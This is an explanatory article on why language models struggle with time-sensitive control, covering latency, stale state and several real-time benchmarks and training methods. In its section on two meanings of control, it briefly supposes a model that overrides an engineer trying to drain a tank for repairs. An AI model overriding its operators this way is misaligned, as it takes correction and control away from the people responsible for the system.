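# Language models in high-stakes and time-sensitive control: why they fail and how far they can be relied on

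## What it takes to control something with a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text one small piece at a time, and then to follow instructions and reason. Besides answering questions, these models now write and run software and operate websites, and in trials they have sent commands to greenhouses and robots. In each of these uses, the model controls something with its own state, which may keep changing whether or not the model has finished its answer.

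Language models perform very unevenly at this kind of work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for arguments that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same autumn, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in *The World Won't Wait*, and it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 on six simple video games, including Snake and Tetris, that kept running while it worked out its moves.

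That contrast is loose because it involves different models on very different problems. The game experiment offers a closer comparison. When Pan and colleagues froze the games during each response, GPT-6.1-sol beat a much faster model called Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol fell well behind Jev on average. Choosing a good move and making it in time are separate abilities, and moving in time depends on both the model and how engineers connect it to the game.

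### From text to action

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are often parts of words. To produce each token, it processes its whole context, which is everything it can read at that moment, including the instructions, the history, any tool results and its own earlier output. It then adds the new token to the context and repeats the step. It produces an order to open a valve in the same way as a proof or a line of code.

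Many current models write reasoning tokens before they answer, which often improves the answer but delays it. If a model generates κ tokens per second and writes n tokens before acting, the action comes n/κ seconds late. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 tokens per second as a rate broadly in line with practical speeds. At that rate, 600 tokens of reasoning, about a page of text, take a little over nine seconds.

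A language model produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to act on that text. The harness describes the situation to the model, collects the response and carries it out. The response may be a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. A model that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and receives the result in this way is called an agent.

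*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version of the loop. The harness builds a context from the history and the current state. The model generates reasoning and then an action, the environment changes in response, and the harness adds all of this to the history before the next round. Schneider and colleagues call this loop synchronous because the environment stays still until the action arrives, however long that takes. Mathematics, coding and most computer use fit this pattern, since a file, for example, does not change while a model reasons about it. Developers also train agents mainly on such tasks. Schneider and colleagues argue that the resulting behaviour transfers poorly to settings that change on their own schedule, which would mean that slowness comes partly from training and not only from hardware.

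Physical control usually needs more than text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) studies agents of this type, which receive screenshots and return mouse and keyboard actions. They often need more than ten seconds to choose an action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output movements, such as a vehicle's path or the motion of a robot's arm. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the approach's breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model that generates robot actions directly.

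Some methods connect a model to a machine without that training. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and carries only its own notes and code into the scored attempts. Decision models instead choose from a fixed set of options, which somebody has to draw up beforehand. They write no free text, which is how one of them, Jev, answers in about half a second.

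### The control loop

Controlling a process means repeating a short cycle of observing its state, deciding what to change, acting, and observing again to see what the action did. Suppose a water tank has a supply that nobody can shut off and a drain valve that the controller can open. The tank has room for another 60 litres, and water is coming in 2 litres per second faster than it leaves, so the controller has a deadline of 30 seconds before the tank overflows.

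Suppose an LLM runs the valve and takes 19 seconds to respond, about the average for GPT-6.1-sol in the games. The valve then needs 6 seconds to open. Engineers distinguish latency, the 19-second wait for the model's response, from action age, the 25 seconds between the observation and the moment the action takes effect. At that action age, the tank survives with 10 litres to spare.

Now suppose the net inflow doubles to 4 litres per second five seconds after the reading. The first five seconds add 10 litres and the remaining 50 litres take another 12.5 seconds, so the tank overflows 17.5 seconds after the reading, before the model has finished its answer. The answer may have been right for the tank at the time of the reading, but the model was working from a stale state, which is information that was true when observed and has since changed.

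Engineers decide what the valve does during those 19 seconds when they design the system around the model. In Pan and colleagues' games, the last accepted control stays in force until a new one arrives. Schneider and colleagues advance the environment at a fixed interval and insert an empty action if the model has not produced one. Either rule leaves the tank's drain shut. An engineer could instead have the valve open whenever an answer is late. The tank would then not flood, even with the same model and the same latency, but some water would be wasted.

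There is also no fixed speed at which a process becomes "real-time". Schneider and colleagues observe that their real-time loop becomes the synchronous one when the interval between changes is long enough. With the original inflow, a tank with room for 6,000 litres would take 50 minutes to overflow, so a 19-second delay would hardly matter. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes trials on a physical greenhouse, where conditions generally change over minutes and hours. The model received high-level goals, consulted past data or a prediction model, and sent commands to the equipment with a short rationale for each.

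A float like the one in a toilet cistern can control the water level in a tank without computing anything. The greenhouse paper argues for using an LLM instead because people can state their aims to it in plain language, and because it can interpret a mixture of sensor readings, tables and documentation without its operator needing much expertise in control. These are good reasons to have the model somewhere in the system, but weaker reasons to have it decide every movement of the valve.

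*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) explains that a model's size and type determine both what it can do and how fast it answers. The whole control system's latency is at least as long as the model's, which limits how quickly the system can react and how often the model can learn from the outcome. In the paper's design, the LLM produces a configuration once per request, and a fast, deterministic controller uses it to act at every step. In the tank, the LLM would choose the target level and the float would maintain it.

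### What a test score covers

There are two ways to test how well the model controls the tank. In an open-loop test, an examiner gives it recorded readings and compares its choices with what a competent operator did. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat. But the model's mistakes don't affect the next reading, which comes from a recording in which the operator opened the valve on time. In a closed-loop test, the model's own choices determine the next water level, so a small early error can lead to a situation that appears nowhere in the recordings.

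Tang and colleagues found that existing tests of streaming models, which take in video or sound continuously, mostly measure perception, the timing of replies and the handling of interruptions, so they built 50 closed-loop web and game tasks. A slow model can still score well on a closed-loop test if the environment pauses while the model computes, and Aggarwal and Welleck point out that benchmarks for computer use generally work that way. A high score on a test with these pauses is good evidence that the model can choose sensible actions, but no evidence that those actions would have arrived in time if the environment had kept running.

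### Two meanings of control

People discussing AI safety often ask whether a language model can be reliably controlled, meaning whether it follows the instructions of the people in charge of it, stays within its permissions, and stops when they tell it to. The similar-sounding question of whether a language model can reliably control something is about the thing being controlled, in this case the tank.

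A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a model might keep the water at exactly the right level for a year and then override an engineer who wants to drain the tank for repairs. Another might follow every instruction precisely but open the valve ten seconds late.

Measures that give people more control over the model can weaken the model's control of the system, and vice versa. Suppose the operator must approve each opening of the valve and takes 10 seconds to read the request. This gives people more control over the model, but the action age in the original example rises from 25 to 35 seconds and the tank overflows. Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments show the reverse. When they allowed the model GPT-6 Astra to run code, it wrote scripts that found moving keys on the screen and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Nobody can approve clicks one by one at that pace,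 so a human supervisor would have to inspect the script before it ran or limit what it could act on.

### What the work demands

In high-stakes, time-sensitive control, the whole system, meaning the model and its connections together, must meet at least four requirements. The system must act before the deadline, perceive its surroundings correctly, track the current state of what it controls, and do all this nearly every time.

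Acting before the deadline takes judgement as well as speed. In Tang and colleagues' example, an agent buying a ticket has to consider whether a seat it saw is still available, cut its reasoning short as the sale closes, and choose between waiting and buying at once. A model that always answered in two seconds would still fail if it bought too early or reasoned about the wrong thing. Schneider and colleagues object to systems that fix the ratio of thinking to acting in advance, because the best amount of reasoning changes from moment to moment.

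Perception and knowledge of the state are easy to confuse. Reading 94 on a gauge that shows 49 is a failure of perception. But suppose a maintenance crew disconnected the drain valve at two o'clock, reconnected it at three, and disconnected it again at four, and no gauge shows whether it is connected. The controller has to work that out from the sequence of log entries, which is called state tracking, and it can get the answer wrong even after reading every entry correctly.

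Control requires consistency, which ordinary test scores measure less well than the other requirements. A controller that takes one reading a minute and handles 99 in 100 correctly still makes about 14 mistakes a day. Tang and colleagues therefore report both the usual success rate and the share of tasks that a model completes in all three of three attempts. Many benchmarks count a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. That measure is reasonable for finding a mathematical proof, because a mathematician can discard the failed attempts, but it is a poor measure for controlling a tank.

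The demands overlap, so the cause of a low score is seldom clear from the score alone. Pan and colleagues gave their models text descriptions of each game, so errors in reading images cannot explain the results. Tang and colleagues labelled everything the model could click in their screenshots, which removes part of the perceptual work. Aggarwal and Welleck supplied plain screenshots, so a failure might come from slowness, misreading the screen or an unfamiliar interface. They addressed this by building a second version of each game that differs only in its timing.

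### High stakes and time pressure

High stakes and time pressure often occur together, but they are different properties. In one Realtime-Bench task, an agent must win a live auction before the bidding closes, under a cap of $3,600. The time pressure is severe, but the stakes are modest because an agent that acts too late only leaves somebody without a purchase. By contrast, engineers checking the spillway calculations for an unbuilt dam have weeks to do it, but a mistake could flood a town.

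Those weeks make an unreliable model much more useful, because the engineers can run it twenty times, compare the answers, and redo by hand any step on which the runs disagree. There was also time to check Alpöge's proof, since the theorem didn't change while dozens of people compiled the proof and several independently written programs checked it. With a tank of acid and a 30-second deadline, there is no time to repeat a 19-second run, so any checking has to happen before the level starts to rise or take almost no time.

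## Delay: the world changes while the model is thinking

A 19-second delay does no harm if the environment waits for the model's answer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents two short programs, one in which the environment waits for the model and one in which it doesn't, that differ in only two lines.

The synchronous loop from the previous section waits for the model. In the real-time loop, the harness shows the model an observation and gives it a fixed interval to respond. When the interval ends, the harness carries out the model's action or, if there is none, a default action such as continuing in the same direction. The environment advances in either case. If a model needs three intervals to decide, the harness takes default actions in the meantime, and the model's eventual action is based on an observation that is three steps old.

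### A safe turn that arrives too late

To measure the delay, Pan and colleagues record three times for every request: when the harness observes the game (tₒ), when the model's response comes back (tᵣ), and when the action takes effect (tₐ). Latency and action age are then

L = tᵣ − tₒ

A = tₐ − tₒ

The result of an action depends on the state of the game at tₐ. Action age is longer than latency whenever a finished answer has to wait until the game next accepts input.

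In one of their Snake games, a small overrun turns a safe move into a fatal one. The snake moves 1.5 times per second, so each step of the game's clock, or tick, lasts 667 milliseconds. At tick 201 the model sees the board and chooses to turn left, which is safe from that square. Its response takes 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake has moved one square down. The snake therefore turns left from the wrong square and runs into a deadly decoy at tick 203. If the harness read the board exactly at tick 201, the latency was 824 milliseconds but the action age was 1,334 milliseconds, because the answer missed tick 202 by 157 milliseconds and wasn't applied until tick 203.

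A model can partly make up for its own delay by choosing a move for the square the snake will have reached by the time its answer arrives. Pan and colleagues' harness allows this by giving the model information about its response delay and letting it choose both a direction and the number of ticks to wait before turning. This works because a snake's next few squares are predictable. The same approach would not work for the water tank in the previous section, where the inflow doubled without warning while the model was still answering.

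### The price of a late answer

For simple cases, the cost of delay follows from arithmetic. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, study software that asks a model for a decision at regular intervals and keeps applying the latest answer until a newer one arrives. In one of their scripted scenarios, a call centre's recorder has to pause while a customer reads out card details. They measure the share of time during which the decision in force is the right one. For a model that is always right but takes effect L seconds late, that share is

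1 − KL/T

where T is the total time and K is the number of stretches over which the right decision stays the same. The formula holds as long as L is shorter than each stretch. Suppose the scenario lasts 120 seconds and has 20 such stretches. A perfect model with a delay of 2.35 seconds leaves the wrong decision, or none, in force for 47 seconds. With only two stretches, the same delay would cost 4.7 seconds.

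Lin and Wang measured a median response time of 2.35 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort. Astra gave the right decision in 1,438 of 1,440 cases when they ignored time. When they counted time, over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds, the right decision was in force only 49.5% of the time. For almost all the remaining time, the decision in force had been right but was now outdated. The decision model Jev took 0.23 seconds and was right in only 62.4% of untimed cases, yet its decision in force was right 58.5% of the time. Its errors were mostly decisions that were wrong when made rather than outdated.

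Which model is better at real-time work depends on how often the right answer changes. Jev leads on Lin and Wang's average, which weights short intervals heavily, but Astra leads if intervals are weighted by their length. At eight seconds between updates, Astra had the right decision in force 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. The scenarios are also synthetic, with every event fixed in advance, so a bad decision never makes the next one harder.

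In Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench (October 2026), games keep running while the model thinks. The benchmark has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six games, and keeps ten per game for the final test. A score of 100 means reaching a reference target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol and Jev on the same test tasks with the game frozen during each response, and then with it running at 1, 1.5, and 2 times normal speed.

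| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (obstacle avoidance) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timed flapping) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

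GPT-6.1-sol's live score in Snake amounts to one piece of food in ten games. Its median response there took 14 seconds, during which the snake moves about 21 squares. The tasks, rules and legal moves were the same in the paused and live conditions, so the fall from 43.9 paused to 1.5 live is a good measure of how much delay lowers this model's score. Delay can't explain why the paused score wasn't closer to 100.

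Jev lost more than half of its score too, even though it usually answers in well under a second. Its average fell further to 10.9 at 1.5 times normal speed and 6.6 at double speed. The sharpest drop came in Snake, from 15.0 to 2.5, when the tick shrank from 667 to 444 milliseconds. At normal speed, 95% of Jev's responses in Snake arrived within 440 milliseconds, so the drop probably came from slower answers that no longer arrived within a tick. The exception was Bird, where Jev scored about the same live as paused. In that game the model picks a whole schedule of flaps, which keeps running between responses. Pan and colleagues suggest that the schedule explains the result, though they did not test it separately.

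Being fast isn't enough either. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested, StartLux 27B had the highest average score when the games kept running, at 16.62. It took 0.82 seconds on average, slower than eight of the other nine decision models. The fastest, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42.

A model that usually responds quickly can still be slow occasionally, and for a controller those few slow responses can matter more than the typical one. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, which its developer promotes for fast inference, had a median response time of 0.88 seconds when playing Mario, but one response in twenty took more than 13.6 seconds. Mario keeps running toward whatever is ahead during that wait.

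These scores don't include time for processing images, since the games came as text, or time for conversation. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on the bomb-defusal game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, models must cooperate by exchanging messages while the bomb's timer runs. Every token they write uses up game time, so a long, careful explanation can be as harmful as slow reasoning. The benchmark also has a paused mode with a step limit, which lets users check whether a team fails for lack of time or understanding.

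### Less reasoning, faster answers

Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol at medium reasoning effort, and it might have done better at a lower setting. At low effort, the three OpenAI models in Lin and Wang's tests had median response times between 2.1 and 2.5 seconds. If GPT-6.1-sol could respond that quickly, it would still miss three ticks in Snake, but it might place a Tetris piece in time. A piece drops one row every 200 to 450 milliseconds, so it takes 4 to 9 seconds to fall down a standard 20-row board.

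But turning reasoning off does not guarantee a quick answer. When Pan and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4.1 Flash without reasoning, it still took 7.72 seconds on average to respond, including network time, and it scored 2.44.

Turning off reasoning reduces accuracy much more in some models than in others. Lin and Wang compared GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna with low reasoning effort and with none. Without reasoning, both answered in about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds. Terra's untimed accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but its faster answers more than made up for this, and the share of time with the right decision in force rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. Luna's untimed accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5%, and its share of time with the right decision in force fell from 45.5% to 30.9%. An engineer can't assume that a good model will be good enough at its quick setting, and has to measure its performance on the job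 in question.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in office-like tasks, where deadlines are minutes rather than milliseconds. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The simulation runs on a research platform from Meta whose clock keeps advancing while the agent works (*ARE*, 2025). In a typical time task, the agent must message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

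Froger and colleagues tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, but their comparison of effort settings for one model is still informative. As GPT-5's effort rose from minimal to low to high, its success rate on tasks that require long sequences of actions rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but its success rate on the time tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero. GPT-4o, a much weaker model overall, scored 5.8% on the time tasks. Froger and colleagues call this inverse scaling, a term for results that get worse as a model gets more capable or does more computation. They attribute it to longer reasoning, which improves the model's actions but delays them past their deadlines.

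To test whether slowness caused the low scores, Froger and colleagues reran the time tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response takes no simulated time. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. This is strong evidence that slowness caused GPT-5's complete failure. Longer thinking did not hurt every model, however. In the normal mode, Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same with extended thinking (8.5%) as without it (8.1%). Froger and colleagues observe that the thinking versions of Claude and Qwen write more tokens at each step but take fewer steps, which makes up for some of the time spent reasoning.

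Even when its reasoning took no time, GPT-5 completed only 34.4% of the time tasks. Some of the failures come from ordinary mistakes, since a time task also involves finding the right people and sending the right messages, and one missing action fails the whole task. But GPT-5 scored twice as high on the long action sequences. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that planning when to wait, check and act is difficult in itself. Other failures come from the harness, which allows one tool call per step, while some tasks need several actions at nearly the same moment. Even a faster or cleverer model could not complete those tasks through the same harness.

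Wen and colleagues varied the time pressure more systematically. They built three games, in which an agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake, or cooks with a partner. The game advances each time the model has written a set number of tokens, from 32,000 down to 4,000, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. Scores run from 0 to 1.

Wen and colleagues compared an agent that reasons at length, using DeepSeek R1, with one that answers at every step without long reasoning, using DeepSeek V3. The R1 agent's average score was 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that no longer existed. Time pressure didn't affect the V3 agent, which always finished within the limit. But its average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, where it went for the nearest reward and trapped itself. Their system, AgileThinker,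 runs both kinds of reasoning at once.

Wen and colleagues tried stopping R1's reasoning at 4,000 tokens, but its average score was 0.01, because an interrupted chain of reasoning usually ends before it reaches an action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash let them set a reasoning budget in advance, but the model often exceeded it. Both results concern models from 2025, but they show that a time limit is useful only if the model can plan its reasoning to fit.

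The games were slow by ordinary standards. DeepSeek's service took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real clock and six minutes per move, the R1 agent scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in the kitchen game.

A simulated clock can make a model look better than it is, so it was sensible to check against a real one. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports on decision models in a game and in a simulation of a conveyor belt. One model had a hit accuracy of 98.6% when the experimenters converted its delay into game ticks, but 83.8% when the game ran at the same time as the model.

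The same experiments show that better judgement helps less when many decisions arrive too late to use. The experimenters made several decision policies skip the same ticks. Performance fell by 2.7 percentage points when the policies skipped 4% of ticks, and by 9.2 points when they skipped about 20%. As they skipped more ticks, the best policy's advantage over a weaker one shrank from 7.1 points to 2.1. A more capable model may therefore do little for a system that already misses many of its deadlines.

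Engineers can also make a model faster without changing how much it writes, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. This compression speeds up the arithmetic but makes the answers less accurate. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5 models, which are small and now old, in the video game *Street Fighter* and in a trading simulation where faster agents get better prices. In the trading simulation, a model with 14 billion parameters made a daily return of 17.2% at 1.3 seconds per decision. Moderate compression cut the time to 0.71 seconds and raised the return to 26.5%. Heavier compression lowered the return to 12.9% at 0.62 seconds and to zero at 0.56 seconds, by which point it had ruined the model.

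A smaller model with 7 billion parameters was faster than any working version of the larger one and lost money at every setting. Kang and colleagues argue that speed can make a poor trader lose money faster. Their figures offer some support, since the version that took 0.62 seconds lost 3.3% and the one that took 0.39 seconds lost 12.9%. But a third version, slightly faster than both, lost only 7.3%, and all the results come from one day's trading in two shares. The comparison between the two model sizes is much more convincing than the ranking of the losing versions.

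In *Street Fighter*, the best player was a model with 3 billion parameters that answered in about 0.2 seconds. A model half that size was faster but played worse. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so answering in less than 0.2 seconds doesn't help. Most physical processes have a similar limit. If a valve takes six seconds to open, a model shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to cut its response time from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds.

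### Keeping track of elapsed time

Even when the model computes quickly, an agent may be working with old information because a user came back after an hour or because nobody has taken a new reading since the morning. The context doesn't include the elapsed time unless the harness adds it.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already retrieved some information, and varied how long the user waited before asking a final question about it. For example, an agent should fetch a share price again after a few minutes but has no reason to recheck the radius of the Earth. Human annotators judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had, and Cheng and colleagues kept the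 cases on which the annotators clearly agreed.

Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because the models had almost no information about how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, even if the old information was still good. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if more messages meant more time had passed. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

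In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge how long dialogues had lasted, answer questions from a user in a hurry, and navigate a game under growing time pressure. They concluded that models do have some awareness of passing time and can shorten their answers for an impatient user without losing accuracy. This ability varied with model size and reasoning ability. The findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because writing less for a user who says they are in a hurry is easier than working out, unprompted, that an hour-old reading may no longer be true.

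In negotiations, telling the model how much time remained made a large difference. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes agents that bargain with each other under a limit. They closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns, but did much worse when it was in real time and they knew only the total time allowed. Telling them at each turn how much time remained raised the odds that an agent would accept an offer more than sixfold, and the offers were no worse. The agents could evidently negotiate to a deadline but could not keep track of how close it was. A harness can easily give them the remaining time using the computer's clock.

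The same fix did little in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, even when they gave the models the exact time elapsed since the last message. A negotiator with 30 seconds left knows it is time to settle, but an agent with a 30-second-old reading also has to judge how quickly that kind of reading changes. Thirty seconds matters for the level in a filling tank but not for a hotel's address. A general reminder about elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few of the other models. Further training on such examples greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from what developers have trained models to do.

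## Ways to make models act in time

A tank keeps filling while a model reasons, but engineers can change when the reasoning happens. In Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker, one model reasons while another acts. In Pan and colleagues' TORSI, a slow model reasons between games and leaves instructions for a fast one. Schneider and colleagues instead train a single model to decide when to stop reasoning and act.

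### Acting on unfinished reasoning

In the main version of AgileThinker, DeepSeek R1 plans at length from a snapshot of the game, while DeepSeek V3 picks every move. Shortly before each step ends, V3 reads the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far. In Stanford SALT Lab's pseudocode, the harness forces V3 to answer if it runs out of time, and R1 continues any unfinished reasoning in the next step.

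Reasoning about an outdated position can still help, because some conclusions stay true for several moves. In one Snake game, V3 alone went for the nearest food and crashed three moves later. R1's reasoning showed that this food led to a crash, but it was based on a position two moves old, and R1 had not yet chosen a move. When Wen and colleagues ran the two models together, V3 used R1's reasoning and steered towards safer food.

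They tested V3 and R1 on games of medium difficulty, and a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, on hard ones. They used V3.2 without thinking for the quick role and with thinking for the slow one. The table gives average scores over the three games.

| Tokens per step | V3 alone | R1 alone | V3 and R1 together | V3.2, no thinking | V3.2, thinking | Both V3.2 modes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
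| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The combination helps most at intermediate speeds. With 32,000 tokens per step, the slow model alone does slightly better. With 4,000, V3.2 without thinking does slightly better on its own, perhaps because the slow model has written too little of use before the quick one has to act. The combination also does better as games get harder. On hard games with 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.50, against 0.15 for V3 alone.

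Someone has to set the quick model's share of each step in advance. With 8,000-token steps, the best share was about 5,000 tokens in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500 tokens, the quick model, V3, had too little time to use R1's reasoning.

AgileThinker also depends on reading the slow model's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the quick model could read only finished plans. In the road game, the two models together scored 0.26 at 4,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.12 for the quick model alone and 0.05 for the slow one alone, but combining them brought no gain at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

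In the test with a real clock and six minutes per move, AgileThinker scored 0.88 in the road game (against 0.24 for V3 alone), 0.45 in Snake (against 0.37) and 0.89 in the kitchen game (against 0.57). This is good evidence for decisions made every few minutes, but not for decisions as fast as those in Pan and colleagues' game, where the snake moves every two-thirds of a second.

### Training under a running clock

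Schneider and colleagues worked with much shorter intervals. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to play Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and the choices that earned more reward become more likely. Each game advanced whenever the model had written a set number of tokens.

Their method, real-time reasoning training, changes ordinary training in three ways. The model practises in games that keep moving while it reasons, so it loses reward if it reasons for too long. Each time the game moves on, the harness inserts the new state into the model's unfinished reasoning, so the model can abandon a plan when a car appears. And the game starts slowly and speeds up. The interval begins at 1,600 tokens and shrinks every 40 training steps. If the target is 50 tokens, the interval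 after k reductions is

1,600 × (50/1,600)^(k/16)

so each reduction removes about a fifth of it.

Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time in Snake to see what each contributed. The scores below are shares of the available reward at intervals of 200, 100 and 50 tokens. The familiar tasks are the same kinds the model trained on, but with new boards.

| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | Unseen, 200 | Unseen, 100 | Unseen, 50 |
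|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (game waits) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states inserted | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

With a time limit of 50 tokens, practice in moving games alone raised the model's score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. The model's size and the time limit stayed the same, so much of the delay problem in these games came from how the model had been trained. The limit was also realistic, because 50 tokens take about 0.8 seconds at 64 tokens per second, which is close to the pace of the Snake game used by Pan and colleagues.

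Inserting new states helped mostly at 200 tokens, and speeding up gradually helped mostly at 100 and 50. Because each row builds on the one above, the experiment doesn't show what either change would do without the others.

In the unseen task, the snake has to eat five numbered pieces of food in order, and touching a later number too soon ends the game. The fully trained model did well at 200 tokens, which suggests it had learned something general about timing, but it scored only 0.60 at the tightest limit, 50 tokens. At that limit, inserting states and speeding up gradually together added just 0.08, and most of the benefit came simply from practising in a moving game.

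Schneider and colleagues also sorted failures in an unseen Frogger task by whether the frog died through a bad move or while the model was still deciding. At 50 tokens, the model with ordinary training lost every game through inaction. Another model, trained with a hard cap on reasoning so that it acted at every step, never lost through inaction but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with the full training won 69%, lost 19% through inaction and 12% through bad moves. At 400 tokens, the capped model won 97% of its games and the fully trained model won 95%, so a fixed limit on reasoning is good enough when there is plenty of time.

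They also tried AgileThinker, which earned on average only 18% of the reward on unseen tasks. But they built it from the 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary training and gave it steps of 50 to 400 tokens. Wen and colleagues used far larger models and much longer steps, so this result is weak evidence about how well their version works.

Inserting new information into a model's reasoning may not work without such training. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open models while they solved mathematics and programming problems. When a correction to the problem arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model failed to check the new information and build it into its solution. Adding a short instruction fixed this on easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder ones.

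When told to hurry on harder problems, some models also stopped reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. When the experimenters forced models to stop reasoning early, some kept reasoning in the answer, making it up to ten times longer. Wu and colleagues could not run these tests on closed commercial models because the providers' interfaces don't let users interrupt the reasoning. For the same reason, an engineer using such a model can't insert new states into its reasoning.

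The evidence for real-time reasoning training comes from one small model playing two simple games with few possible moves. The method also requires the trainer to control the clock so that the environment can speed up gradually. A trainer can't slow down real traffic, so training a model for physical control this way would need a good simulator.

### Learning between games

In TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement), Pan and colleagues use GPT-6.1-sol, which was far too slow for their live games, as a teacher for the fast decision model Jev, without retraining anything. The teacher is never used while the game is running.

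Each round of teaching starts with Jev playing ten practice tasks per game at full speed. The teacher looks for causes of failure in the records, which include how long each action took to arrive. It then returns to saved moments in those games, with the game paused or slowed, and tries different moves. It drafts instructions based on the results and revises them after Jev tries them at its normal speed. Pan and colleagues adopt the new instructions for a game only if Jev's average rises with them on ten separate validation tasks, and they measure the final result on ten more.

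The instructions are short rules for recognisable situations. In Mario, Jev should release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, it should check the turn after the next one and keep an escape route open, even if that means leaving food behind.

Two rounds raised Jev's average test score from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100.

| Game | Jev before | Jev after |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.8 | 25.0 |
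| Snake | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Temple | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| River | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Bird | 7.1 | 16.0 |

For Mario and Temple, the second round's instructions failed the validation test, so Pan and colleagues kept the first round's. The whole process cost about $24 in model fees. Three existing methods for improving a model's instructions from experience cost about as much and reached between 13.22 and 16.59, though Pan and colleagues did not give all the methods the same amount of practice.

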